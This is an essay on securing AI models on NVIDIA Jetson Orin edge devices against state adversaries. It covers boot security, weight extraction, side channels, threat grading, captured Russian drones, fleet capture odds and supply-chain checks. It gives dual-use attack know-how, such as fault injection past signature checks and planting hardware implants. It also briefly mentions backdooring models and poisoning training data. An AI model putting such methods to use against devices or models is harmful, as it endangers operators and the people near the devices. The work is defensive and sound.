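# Securing AI models on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin and similar edge hardware against state adversaries

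## The Jetson AGX Orin and how it runs a model

The Jetson AGX Orin is a small computer that NVIDIA sells for running AI models inside machines such as robots, vehicles, drones and cameras. Running a trained model on a device in the field instead of on a remote server is called edge inference. It lets the machine react at once and keep working without a radio link. The model also travels with the machine, to places where an adversary may get hold of both.

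Governments and their suppliers already build such machines. In January 2026, at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, a drone carrying a Jetson Orin Nano, the AGX Orin's smaller sibling, found vehicles on the ground, ranked them and flew at the one it ranked highest. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the supplier's own account, describes a small image-recognition model that processed each camera frame on board in about 30 milliseconds, with no operator involved during the pursuit. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) also names the computer. However, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human, and a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), says that a pilot stood by and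 the radio link stayed open throughout. The accounts disagree about which drone flew but agree that the model ran on the aircraft.

In the United States, the drone maker AeroVironment built a Jetson Orin into its VAPOR CLE reconnaissance helicopter, along with software that recognises targets. Sealevel's *Seeing the Unseen* describes a sealed, fanless computer that contains the AGX Orin itself, which the company markets for military threat detection. Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts show that the module has entered the military supply chain but not how many are in service. Russian forces also appear to use it, based on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

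### The hardware

The Jetson AGX Orin is a module, 100 by 87 by 16 millimetres, that holds the processor and memory. NVIDIA's data sheet (2023) lists a 64GB version, a 32GB version and a hardened Industrial version. Each is built around a single chip, Orin, which combines general-purpose processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU) and several specialised engines. The 64GB version has 12 Arm Cortex-A78AE cores running at up to 2.2 GHz. Its GPU belongs to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and has 2,048 ordinary arithmetic cores and 64 tensor cores, which multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Two deep learning accelerators can run image-recognition networks, leaving the GPU free for other tasks.

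NVIDIA rates the AGX Orin at 275 trillion operations a second (TOPS), 170 from the GPU and 105 from the accelerators. This is a maximum that assumes 8-bit integers and "sparse" networks. *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin Series* (Karumbunathan, 2022) explains that in these networks only two of every four weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are nonzero.

The processor cores, the GPU and the accelerators all share one memory. kvynlim calls this a unified memory architecture in *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin*. In the 64GB version, this memory can transfer up to 204.8 gigabytes a second. In a typical server, the graphics card has its own memory, which holds the model separately from the main processor's data. For permanent storage, the module has 64GB of flash for the operating system and files, 64MB of boot flash for the start-up software, and a separate 8MB flash for keys.

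The module needs a carrier board, often from another maker, which supplies its power and connectors through a 699-pin socket. The debugging port, the serial console and the signal that forces the chip into recovery mode also pass through that socket. In recovery mode, the chip accepts software over USB so that a technician can install or repair a device. The carrier board's designer therefore has a lot of influence over what someone with a cable can reach. NVIDIA's developer kit, which engineers use for prototypes, has a visible recovery button and debugging header, and both remain if a prototype on that board is put into service.

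NVIDIA's current specifications for the Orin family, and those for the newer Thor in Pathak (2025), in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*, compare as follows.

| Module | Rated AI performance | Memory | Storage on the module | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 TOPS | 64GB | 64GB | 15–60 W |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 248 TOPS | 64GB, error-correcting | 64GB | 15–75 W |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 241 TOPS | 32GB | 64GB | 15–60 W |
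| Orin NX | 117 or 157 TOPS | 8 or 16GB | none | 10–40 W |
| Orin Nano | 34 or 67 TOPS | 4 or 8GB | none | 7–25 W |
| Thor (T4000, T5000) | 1,200 or 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations a second | 64 or 128GB | none | 40–130 W |

The Thor figures aren't directly comparable with the rest because they count lower-precision arithmetic. Pathak's claim that Thor has up to 7.5 times the AGX Orin's AI compute matches the ratio of 2,070 to 275, which mixes the two kinds of arithmetic. Pathak gives the T5000 517 TOPS on 8-bit integers without assuming a sparse network, so the like-for-like gap is smaller. The storage column matters more for security, because an Orin NX, an Orin Nano or a Thor keeps its model on an external drive, which a thief may be able to unplug in seconds. Most of what follows still applies to all the Orin modules, since they share one chip architecture.

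### From power-on to a running model

When the power comes on, two small processors start first while the main processor cores stay off, as NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow* describes for the company's automotive computers. One manages start-up and power, and the other is a security controller. Each begins by running code from read-only memory inside the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*, the boot ROM then reads a configuration table from flash and uses it to verify the software to load next. The table contains the size, address and hash (a digital fingerprint) of each piece of that software. The security controller holds the keys for checking both NVIDIA's signatures and the device owner's.

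This fixed code and its keys form the root of trust, the part of the chip on which every later security check depends. Nothing beneath the root can check it, and if an attacker subverts it, the later checks become worthless. Nobody can rewrite read-only memory, so a flaw there can last as long as the chip. Secure boot extends the trust to later stages by having each stage check the signature of the next before running it. This works for the owner's own software only after the owner has set a key in the chip's fuses, which are bits that can't be changed back once set.

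The first replaceable stage, MB1, sets up the memory and reserves parts of it for particular uses. NVIDIA signs and encrypts MB1 with its own key and supplies it only as a binary. An owner can configure MB1 but cannot inspect it or substitute their own version, so anyone who deploys a Jetson has to trust NVIDIA. Boot then moves to the main processor cores, which run MB2 and then UEFI, the industry-standard firmware that finds and starts the operating system. NVIDIA publishes its UEFI source code.

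Before Linux starts, the firmware also sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. On Jetson it runs OP-TEE, an open-source system. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes two "worlds" on the same processor. Linux and ordinary programs run in the normal world, while small trusted applications run in the secure world and answer requests through a defined interface. A trusted application can decrypt data on request without releasing the key, so an intruder who controls Linux still does not have the key. The intruder may be able to request decryptions, though, as the legitimate program does.

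Linux comes next, and two NVIDIA components run models on top of it. CUDA lets programs use the GPU for general computing, and TensorRT prepares and runs neural networks. NVIDIA's latest package, JetPack 7.2.2, combines Linux kernel 6.8 and Ubuntu 24.04 with CUDA 13.2.2 and TensorRT 11.4.1. The JetPack 7 line has supported Orin only since version 7.2, released on 2 June 2026. The older JetPack 6 line, which NVIDIA has also updated, uses kernel 5.15 and Ubuntu 22.04, and many fielded devices presumably still run it. An assessor should find out which line a device runs before relying on any description of its defences, including the description of the boot sequence above, which NVIDIA wrote for JetPack 6.

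NVIDIA's *Security* lists further protections in Jetson Linux, including disk encryption, memory encryption and a safeguard against returning to older, weaker software. Most of them are not active until the owner sets them up.

### Where an attacker could read the model

A model begins as a file of weights on the computer where its developers trained it. Anyone who copies that file has the whole model and can run it on almost any hardware or retrain it for other purposes.

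TensorRT then compiles the weights into an engine file for one type of GPU. According to Karumbunathan, it can round the weights to 8-bit integers, merge several operations into one and pick the algorithms that run fastest on the target chip. The engine file is harder to interpret and less portable than the original model, but it ordinarily contains the weights and is not encrypted. Anyone can buy a matching Jetson, so a thief may be able to run the file without understanding it.

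Unless the owner has encrypted the device's storage, anyone who can read the flash chip or remove the drive can read the engine file. When the inference program starts, it loads the engine into memory. Disk encryption does not protect this copy, because the system decrypts the file when reading it. An intruder with full control of Linux can copy the model from memory, and someone with probes on the module might read it off the wires between the memory chips and the processor if memory encryption is off. In the AGX Orin's deep-sleep state, the processor cores lose power but the memory keeps its contents, so a device that appears to be off may still hold the model in memory.

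The GPU reads a model's weights from memory repeatedly as the model runs. Pathak reports tests on an Orin of a language model with 7 billion weights at 4 bits each, or about 3.5 gigabytes in total. The GPU needs nearly all of these weights for each word or word fragment the model produces. At the AGX Orin's full memory speed, the GPU could read the whole set 58 times a second. The weights must be unencrypted inside the GPU because its tensor cores cannot multiply encrypted numbers.

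A side channel is a physical by-product of computing that reveals the data being processed. A chip draws slightly different currents for different numbers, and changing currents give off electromagnetic fields. An attacker with a probe close to the chip can record those fields during one run of the model, and this recording is called a trace. With many traces, the attacker can use statistics to find which values of a weight best fit the signal. Encrypting the disk or memory does not prevent this. A software update can change the signal. JetPack 7.2 gave the 32GB module a faster mode that raised its rating from 200 to 241 TOPS, and its maximum GPU clock is now 1.3 GHz, up from 939 MHz in the data sheet. Side-channel measurements made before such a change may no longer describe the device.

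The model's last step is to produce an output. Anyone who can feed it their own inputs and collect the outputs can train an imitation without access to the weights. Outputs also accumulate on the device. The Swedish drone saved each detection, with its object class, confidence and time, to an onboard database, and shared that record by radio with the ground station and other drones whenever a link was available. A captor who read the database would learn what the drone had seen, even if the model stayed locked.

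Unlike the other routes, fault injection disrupts the chip as it runs. The attacker disturbs it at a chosen moment, for example through its supply voltage, so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. If that instruction would have rejected unsigned software, the software runs. Code review will not reveal the weakness when the code is correct and the chip fails to execute it properly. The AGX Orin module has its own voltage regulators between the carrier board's supply and the chip, so an attacker will probably have to work on the module itself. An attacker who has captured the device has the access and time to do this.

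### Why a server's defences do not carry over

A server in a guarded data centre gets much of its security from its surroundings. Few people can enter the room, and cameras record those who do. Staff can use the server's network connection to notice trouble, install fixes within hours and withhold keys if it behaves oddly. A Jetson in a vehicle or on a mast has no guarded room and often no network connection, so its owner may learn of tampering late or never.

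The device also has to start unattended. A drone, for example, has to boot when someone connects the battery, without an administrator to type a passphrase or release a key over the network, as one could for a server. Whatever unlocks the drone's storage must therefore already be on board, so an adversary who captures the drone gets both the encrypted model and the means of decrypting it. Much of the engineering on Jetson aims to make those means hard to extract or misuse.

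Protections also have little time and power available to them. The Swedish drone flew at roughly 20 metres a second, so it covered 0.6 metres during each 30-millisecond inference. Scaleout notes that errors in estimated position grow with speed and delay. A protection that doubled the delay would make those estimates less accurate, and adding a second computer is harder on an aircraft than in a data centre. NVIDIA specifies five years of continuous operation for the standard AGX Orin and ten for the Industrial version, so a unit that enters service at the end of 2026 may face the attack techniques of 2031 or 2036.

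How much all this matters depends on whose territory the device is in. A government that sends devices abroad can choose its suppliers, keep spares, examine returned units in its own laboratories and plan for some losses. The hostile state can get access to a device only before delivery, during a careless stop, or after capture. Delaying the attacker by a few months may be enough if the government can replace the model and its keys in that time.

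An operator is in a much weaker position when its device is within a hostile government's reach, as with a foreign company that has cameras in such a country or an aid organisation that has a diagnostic computer in a clinic there. The adversary may control customs, the telephone network and the police. Its agents can remove the device at night, put it back and return the next week, and they can order local staff to hand over passwords. Properly configured fuses and encryption still make the model harder to copy, but they don't protect an employee who is arrested. This operator has more reason to keep its most valuable model out of the country and run a less valuable one on the device.

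## Deciding what to defend and against whom

A threat model is a written statement of what an operator wants to protect, from whom, and what access and resources those adversaries have. The operator should write it before configuring the device, because most protections on a Jetson have drawbacks. Burning a fuse is permanent, for instance, and a locked device is harder to repair in the field. Without a threat model, the operator can't tell which drawbacks to accept, and an assessor has no standard for judging the finished device.

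### What an operator could lose

Most people think first of protecting the weights. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes them as the core intellectual property of an AI system and warns of both theft and alteration. In a military setting, theft gives an enemy an exact copy to experiment on. An army that has stolen a vehicle-detection model can photograph its own trucks under different netting and see which netting hides them from the model, without its opponent learning of the tests.

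The list of object classes the model is trained to detect is a separate asset from the weights, and it shows what the operator cares about. It may take up only a few hundred bytes, often in a plain text file next to the engine file. An operator can easily encrypt the weights and forget this file.

Stored sensor data includes camera images, detections and any maps loaded for navigation. Some of it, such as a planned route, is worth little after the flight, but a picture of someone who met a patrol can endanger that person for years.

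A key is as valuable as what it gives access to, so a key shared by the whole fleet is more valuable than one that decrypts a single device's disk. A key that signs software updates is more valuable still, so it should never be stored on a fielded device.

The remaining two assets are correct output and availability. For many missions, correct output is the most important asset to protect, ahead of the secrecy of the weights. Operators tend to worry about availability because they notice when a device stops working, but that also means they can send a patrol when a surveillance post fails. If an adversary alters the post to ignore one type of truck, it continues to send normal reports, which give operators no reason to send one.

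For each asset, the threat model should record how long it must stay protected and how many other devices hold a copy. Two hundred devices can each have their own disk key, but they will normally all run the same model, so losing one device exposes the weights used on all of them.

### Grading adversaries by resources

"A state adversary" is too vague to design against. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to divide attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC). Each grade describes a single operation, not the organisation behind it, so the same intelligence agency can run operations at several grades.

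| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual criminals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
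| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond to these grades. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but it is more cautious about an SL5 system, which only "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most operations at OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the method from weights to research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and kept the five grades unchanged.

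OC4 is probably the right grade for most government devices in the field. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so breaking into a captured military computer could easily be one of them. Few states would spend a billion dollars on an OC5 operation to steal a vehicle detector. Weights that would justify an OC5 operation should not be on a Jetson in the field, because a device on a mast cannot have the protections proposed for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for that level, would require an isolated network inside a shielded building, with two people present whenever anyone enters the sensitive areas.

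The budgets need care when a defence is judged by what it would cost to break. RAND points out that a state's cost for one more attack is far lower than the total, because the state has already paid to develop the technique and can use it again. This is especially true of attacks on a mass-produced chip. If a laboratory spends $5 million learning to defeat Orin's start-up checks, defeating them on a second captured Orin may take a few days' work. The budgets may also understate what weaker attackers can do. IFP, an American think tank, predicts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. An operator who plans against OC3 today should allow for OC3 attackers who can do what only OC4 could do in 2024.

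RAND also assumed much larger models, with weights that take up terabytes. That size makes copying them slow and easier to notice. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar assumption when they propose physically limiting how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. But the 3.5-gigabyte language model described earlier fits on a cheap memory stick, and someone who has taken the drive does not need a network connection.

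### Grading adversaries by access

RAND's scale combines an attacker's resources and access into a single ranking. This is reasonable for a data centre, where getting close to a server takes money, planning or an insider. But a teenager with a ladder can reach a camera on a hillside post, and a border guard can seize it without breaking local law. The threat model for a field device should therefore grade access separately from resources.

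The *Threat Model* for OpenPRoT, an open-source root-of-trust project, rates attackers by their type of access, skill, knowledge of the target and equipment. The project's developers took this method from smartcard evaluation. A Jetson operator should assume that attackers know the device well, because they can read NVIDIA's public documentation and practise on as many units as they can afford before touching the operator's own.

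Five grades of access cover most cases:

- **Remote.** The attacker can reach the device over a network or radio link, or can put things in front of its camera.
- **Local user.** The attacker can run programs on the device with ordinary permissions, perhaps through a stolen password or a flaw in another program.
- **Minutes of touch.** The attacker can open the case, connect a cable or swap a drive, and then leave before anyone notices.
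- **Permanent possession.** The attacker has captured or stolen the device and can take it apart in a laboratory.
- **Before delivery.** The attacker handles the hardware or software before the operator does, at the factory, at a reseller or in customs.

The table below sets these against the assets, for a device on which the owner has not turned on any protections.

| Asset | Remote | Local user | Minutes of touch | Permanent possession | Before delivery |
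|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train an imitation from the outputs | Copy the engine file if permissions allow | Copy or swap the drive | Copy the file at leisure | Plant software that sends the model out later |
| What the model looks for | Infer it from what the device reacts to | Read the class list | Copy it with the drive | Read it, then test the model on any image | Copy it if the supplier installs the model |
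| Stored sensor data | Intercept what the device transmits | Read images and logs | Copy recent data | Recover everything, including some deleted files | Plant software that collects it later |
| Keys | Steal them through a software flaw | Ask the device to use them | Start altered software that asks for them | Attack the chip itself | Keep a copy, or install the attacker's own |
| Correct output | Stage scenes that fool the model | Change settings or swap the model | Swap the model and put the device back | Rehearse deceptions for use on other devices | Hide a backdoor in the model or firmware |
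| Availability | Jam the link or crash the program | Stop the program | Cut the power | Complete loss of the device | Plant a fault that appears later |

Which column is worst depends on what is being defended. Permanent possession is the most dangerous kind of access for anything secret. A few unnoticed minutes are worse for the correctness of the output, because an operator knows not to trust a post that has vanished but has no reason to distrust one that lost contact for ten minutes during a storm.

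An attacker's grade on one scale also limits what they can do on the other. An OC1 thief who captures a device will look for an unencrypted disk and try nothing more. Only a well-equipped laboratory is likely to recover weights from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are. An operator therefore has to choose a cell in the table and a grade of attacker together.

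Manufacturers will not decide for the operator what to defend and against whom. Thiergart and colleagues found that even for the much more expensive chips in AI data centres, commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, on the assumption that someone else secures the room.

### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The clearest public case of a captured Jetson is the Russian one mentioned earlier. On 6 July 2026, a small Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that the drone's operators had sent it towards the petrol station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, without them. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the NVIDIA module was not encrypted, and that they could see the terrain images it used to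 navigate and examine code that revealed which types of target it had learned to recognise.

In the table's terms, the investigators had permanent possession of an unprotected device. They got at least two of the listed items, the stored data and the target list. Neither Kramer nor the officials mention the weights, but if the code was readable, the model probably was too.

Much of this depends on the officials' word. Reporters from *The New York Times*, which published Kramer's story, saw debris from two other drones and photographed the modules inside. NVIDIA confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin, so the hardware is well established. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. The officials have apparently not published the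 terrain images or the code either. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) argues that readable code is much better evidence than a chip on a circuit board, because it shows what the chip was for. That is right in principle, but so far outsiders have only a description of the code.

The reports do not identify the module. Kramer gives a price of a few hundred dollars, which suggests an Orin Nano or Orin NX rather than the more expensive AGX Orin. If so, the investigators may simply have unplugged its external drive and read it on another computer.

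Investigators have found Orin modules in other Russian weapons as well. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), a November survey by a Ukrainian outlet, lists four types:

- The Molniya, which Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026.
- The V2U attack drone, whose computer is a Chinese-made Leetop A203 built around an Orin.
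- A version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 with a camera, found in June 2025.
- The S-71M Monochrome, a cruise missile launched from aircraft.

The evidence about what the modules did in these weapons varies. For the missile, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. For the Shahed, UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes the computer allows target recognition, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relies on a Ukrainian general who described one version as a drone that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes". All these claims come from the Ukrainian side, which is a party to the war but also has the wreckage.

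If Russia had encrypted the storage and tied the key to fuses in the chip, the investigators could not have read the drive on another computer. They would have needed an intact module and a way past its start-up checks. That might have taken them months, or they might have failed. Badly configured encryption would have delayed them much less, because flaws in how a device unlocks its storage can expose the key.

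Other findings did not require reading the module. Investigators could see that the drones had cameras but no antennas. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that markings on the missile's module showed it was made in March 2025, which is useful to anyone tracing how it got around export controls. The pattern of strikes also partly revealed the choice of target. DroneXL cites the city's acting mayor, who counted 54 drone strikes on petrol stations in 24 days, though not all of those drones were autonomous. With a working module, investigators could also have shown pictures of different objects to the camera to see which ones it reacted to, without breaking the encryption.

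The case also shows why an operator should not count on a weapon to destroy its own computer. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that some of the AI-guided drones failed to explode and stayed intact.

### A fleet of 200 posts

Suppose a government runs 200 unattended surveillance posts along a contested border. Each has a camera, an AGX Orin and the same vehicle-recognition model, and occasionally connects to headquarters by radio. Suppose also that each post has a 2% chance of being captured in any year. This figure is invented, but an operator with a few years of records could replace it with a real one.

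The expected number of captures is 200 × 0.02, or four a year. The chance that a given post survives the year is 0.98. If captures are independent of one another, the chance that all 200 survive is 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, which comes to about 1.8%. So the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%.

Someone responsible for a single post could reasonably call capture unlikely, but whoever is responsible for the fleet has to plan on it as surely as on battery failures. Better fences would not change this much. To bring the chance of at least one capture across the fleet down to 5% a year, each post's risk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.026%, a nearly 80-fold reduction.

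The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that captures are independent. A raiding party that takes one post may well take its neighbours on the same night. If the posts were in 50 groups of four and each group always fell together, the expected loss would still be four posts a year, but the chance of at least one capture would drop to 64%. If captures were independent but each post's yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 2%, that chance would be 63% and the expected loss one post a year. In either case, a prudent operator would still plan for capture.

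The number of losses will also vary from year to year. If captures are independent, eight or more posts are captured in about one year in twenty, and planning for up to eight is enough in 98% of years. These figures include only the captures that the operator knows about, so they leave out any post that someone opened and put back.

The timing matters most for the weights, because every post carries the same ones. The first capture comes after about three months on average, with a 29% chance that it comes in the first month. If the adversary then needs six months in a laboratory to extract the model, the weights will stay secret for about nine months on average after the posts go into service. A government that replaces the model every six months will usually do so before the adversary extracts it, but over five years with the same model, the encryption will probably protect the weights for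 only a small part of that time.

Keys are different, because the operator can give each post its own, so that four captures expose only four posts. If all 200 posts share a key, one capture exposes them all. A similar problem can arise by accident when a technician sets up one device and copies its disk to all the others. A security alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, describes a Jetson flaw (CVE-2026-24148) that may expose information across all systems with the same machine ID, which is supposed to be unique to each device.

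From all this, the government could write a threat model along these lines:

*The weights and class list must stay secret for six months after each release, against an OC4 adversary who captures up to eight posts a year and keeps them. No captured post may hold a key that unlocks another post or lets someone impersonate it. If anyone with an hour's access to a post changes its software or model, headquarters must find out the next time the post connects.*

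An assessor can test each of these sentences, unlike "The system must be secure against state actors." The first of these sentences, for instance, requires the protection to withstand about six months of laboratory work, because the first capture may come within days of a release.

### Why severity scores mislead here

Once the devices are in service, the operator must decide which newly reported software flaws to fix first. Most organisations sort flaws by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores of 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. A busy team may leave a medium flaw unfixed for months.

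In March 2026 NVIDIA disclosed that Jetson Linux wrongly left a service that handles disk-encryption keys switched on during start-up. *CVE-2026-24153* (2026), a record from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, rates the attack as low in complexity and its effect on confidentiality as high, but gives the flaw a medium score of 5.2. The score is only medium largely because the attacker needs physical access to the device. The scoring system, CVSS 3.1, multiplies the part of the score for ease of attack by 0.85 if the attack works over a network, but by only 0.2 if it needs physical access. With the network value and all else unchanged, the score would be 7.7.

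NVIDIA disclosed another start-up flaw on the same day. It lets someone with physical access run their own code without a password, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) scores it at 7.6. The score would be 10.0, the maximum, if the flaw could be exploited over a network. Using the newer Thor modules would not have avoided the flaw, since NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) lists them as affected.

*CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, explains that flaws requiring physical access score lower because more people can attack a device across a network than can get their hands on it. This is reasonable for a software company with a million customers, most of whom keep their computers indoors. It is the wrong assumption for the 200 posts, because their operator already expects to lose four a year to an adversary who wants what is on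 them, and the threat model therefore treats physical access as certain.

Automated services can make the problem worse. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) rates the disk-key flaw as "Low Risk", at 21.6 out of 100, and advises readers to monitor for updates. The rating is based partly on an estimated 0.01% likelihood of exploitation. Such estimates come from observed attacks, usually on the internet, so they don't account for a state laboratory opening a captured drone, which nobody outside the laboratory would see.

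The CVSS documentation does not recommend using the score alone to judge risk, and it provides a way to adjust it. An operator can mark confidentiality as especially important for a particular system, which raises the score of the disk-key flaw from 5.2 to 7.2, a high rating. A simpler rule for a fleet like the 200 posts is to ignore the access component and consider what the flaw would give to someone who already has the device. The ordinary score is reasonable for a Jetson in a locked server room.

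### When there is little to protect

Some engineers will object that all this is excessive for the work most of these devices do, and it is a strong objection. Many Jetsons run an object detector that anyone can download, perhaps with some extra training on a few thousand pictures. RAND itself says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The data may be worthless within hours, and an adversary who wants the hardware can buy it from a reseller. Protection also costs money and causes failures of its own. If a technician loses the keys to a locked device or sets its fuses incorrectly, the operator may have to throw it away.

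Russia may have been sensible not to encrypt the Molniya's module. The drone was cheap and experimental, and its terrain images were useful only for flights over one city. Its developers may have cared more about making quick changes between test flights than about what Ukraine might read. Still, the officials say they learned which objects the system looked for, and a defender who knows this can build decoys or move the tanks. Whether this risk outweighed the convenience depends on how long Russia meant to use the same model, which outsiders do not know.

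The objection is strongest against protecting weights and much weaker for the other assets. A post that runs a public model can still hold a password for the headquarters network or a month of pictures of passersby. An adversary can also swap in an altered model as easily when the original is public as when it is secret, and the operator will be just as badly misled. So an operator who believes that a mission exposes little should go through the table row by row and write down what an adversary would gain from each. If an adversary would gain nothing in any row except availability, the operator can spend the money on spare devices.

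## Buying and accepting hardware, software and models

An adversary who handles a device before delivery has an advantage over one who steals it later, because the owner has never seen the device in a good state to compare it with. Intelligence agencies have used this advantage. Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014) reproduces a document in which a manager at the US National Security Agency describes intercepting parcels of network equipment, fitting implants and sending the parcels on to their buyers.

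A buyer can limit how many people get the chance to alter a device, and can then replace or check whatever those people touched.

### Who could alter what

| Part | Who usually handles it first | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Orin chip and module | NVIDIA, its chip factory and assemblers, distributors | The chip's circuits, other components on the module, the fuses |
| Carrier board | The board's maker, the integrator, couriers | Extra chips on the serial console, recovery signal or camera lines |
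| Boot flash | The integrator, anyone with a USB cable | Start-up software and its settings |
| System image | NVIDIA for the base, the integrator for the rest | The Linux kernel, drivers, user accounts, remote access |
| Containers (programs packed with the libraries they need) | Whoever publishes the base package, the integrator | Any library that runs beside the model |
| Weights | The model's developer, a download site, the integrator | The model's behaviour, or code hidden in the file |
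| Training data | Labelling contractors, owners of the websites it came from | Examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour |

Some of these attacks are much harder than others. An adversary would have to infiltrate NVIDIA or its factory to alter the chip, and the change might reach thousands of other customers, any of whom could find it. A courier can alter the boot flash in a few minutes with a cable. The buyer can undo most of the easier changes by reinstalling the software.

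The carrier board is harder to deal with, because it is cheap to alter and reinstalling the software does not undo the alteration. *Planting Tiny Spy Chips in Hardware Can Cost as Little as $200* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip, about five millimetres across, to the circuit board of a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started, the chip created an administrator account through the firewall's serial port. An implant on a Jetson's carrier board could attempt a similar attack if the operator left the serial console switched on.

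A buyer also can't count on NVIDIA to know where its products have been. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes computers with the company's chips are being smuggled, through a supply chain he called "complicated and vast". Huang was talking about far larger machines, but the Orin modules in Russian weapons must also have passed through several intermediaries.

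### Whose key controls the module

A new Jetson normally arrives with no owner's key in its fuses. According to a post in *Protecting UEFI secure boot configuration from physical attack*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, software for such a module is signed with a "null" key by default. The boot ROM therefore has no owner's key to check the software against, and it will start whatever was last installed over a cable, regardless of who installed it.

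Whoever burns a key into the fuses ends this openness and controls which start-up software the module will accept. If an integrator burned its own key before delivery, it can sign new start-up software for that module for the rest of the module's life, and so can anyone who steals the key or a government that orders the integrator to hand it over. The buyer cannot remove the key from the fuses, and if the integrator goes bankrupt and its signing key is lost, nobody can update the start-up software.

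Integrators often have an innocent reason for fusing modules, because a factory can do it faster than a customer can. In Factory Secure Key Provisioning, a method NVIDIA documents, the owner puts the keys in an encrypted and signed package, and the factory burns them from it. A buyer who needs factory fusing should insist on this method and generate the keys itself. For a few hundred devices, it is simpler to buy unfused modules and fuse them in the buyer's own laboratory after the tests below. Unfused modules are open to tampering in transit, but the buyer will overwrite their software anyway.

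Correctly set fuses do not protect everything a module uses to boot. The user who started the forum thread pointed out that the keys for checking the Linux kernel are stored in UEFI's settings, in ordinary flash memory, and that those settings were not signed. Someone with a flash programmer could therefore add their own key without touching the fuses. Someone apparently from NVIDIA replied, recommending a secure flash chip and explaining that NVIDIA uses ordinary flash because its products are mostly development kits. NVIDIA's current security guide has a chapter on protecting these settings, so the weakness may now have a software fix. A buyer should still treat the contents of the boot flash as suspect on arrival, even on a correctly fused module.

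### Acceptance tests, in order

The buyer should first obtain the serial number of every module and carrier board from the seller, by a separate route from the parcel, and compare the numbers on arrival. The seller should also supply a list of the software components and a record of who held the goods at each stage. These checks detect grey-market stock and crude substitutions, but they don't detect a board that an agent has altered and resealed in its box, because the serial numbers will still match. A border force that needs 220 boards should draw them from a distributor's general stock if it can, rather than order them to its own address, so that the adversary can't tell which boards are meant for it.

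The next test is to compare the module and carrier board with a known sample of each, bought earlier through a different seller. Inspectors photograph both sides of each board, match the components one by one and use X-rays to see components hidden under others. They will get false alarms, because makers change suppliers for small components without notice. They will also miss an altered chip if the adversary has put it in the same package as the original. If the known sample came through the same compromised channel, they may miss all the tampering.

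It is tempting to inspect only some of the boards. Suppose the government with the 200 surveillance posts buys 220 carrier boards, including spares, and an adversary has altered five of them. If inspectors X-ray 20 boards chosen at random, the chance that all five altered boards are among the 200 they skip is

(200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (220 × 219 × 218 × 217 × 216) ≈ 62%.

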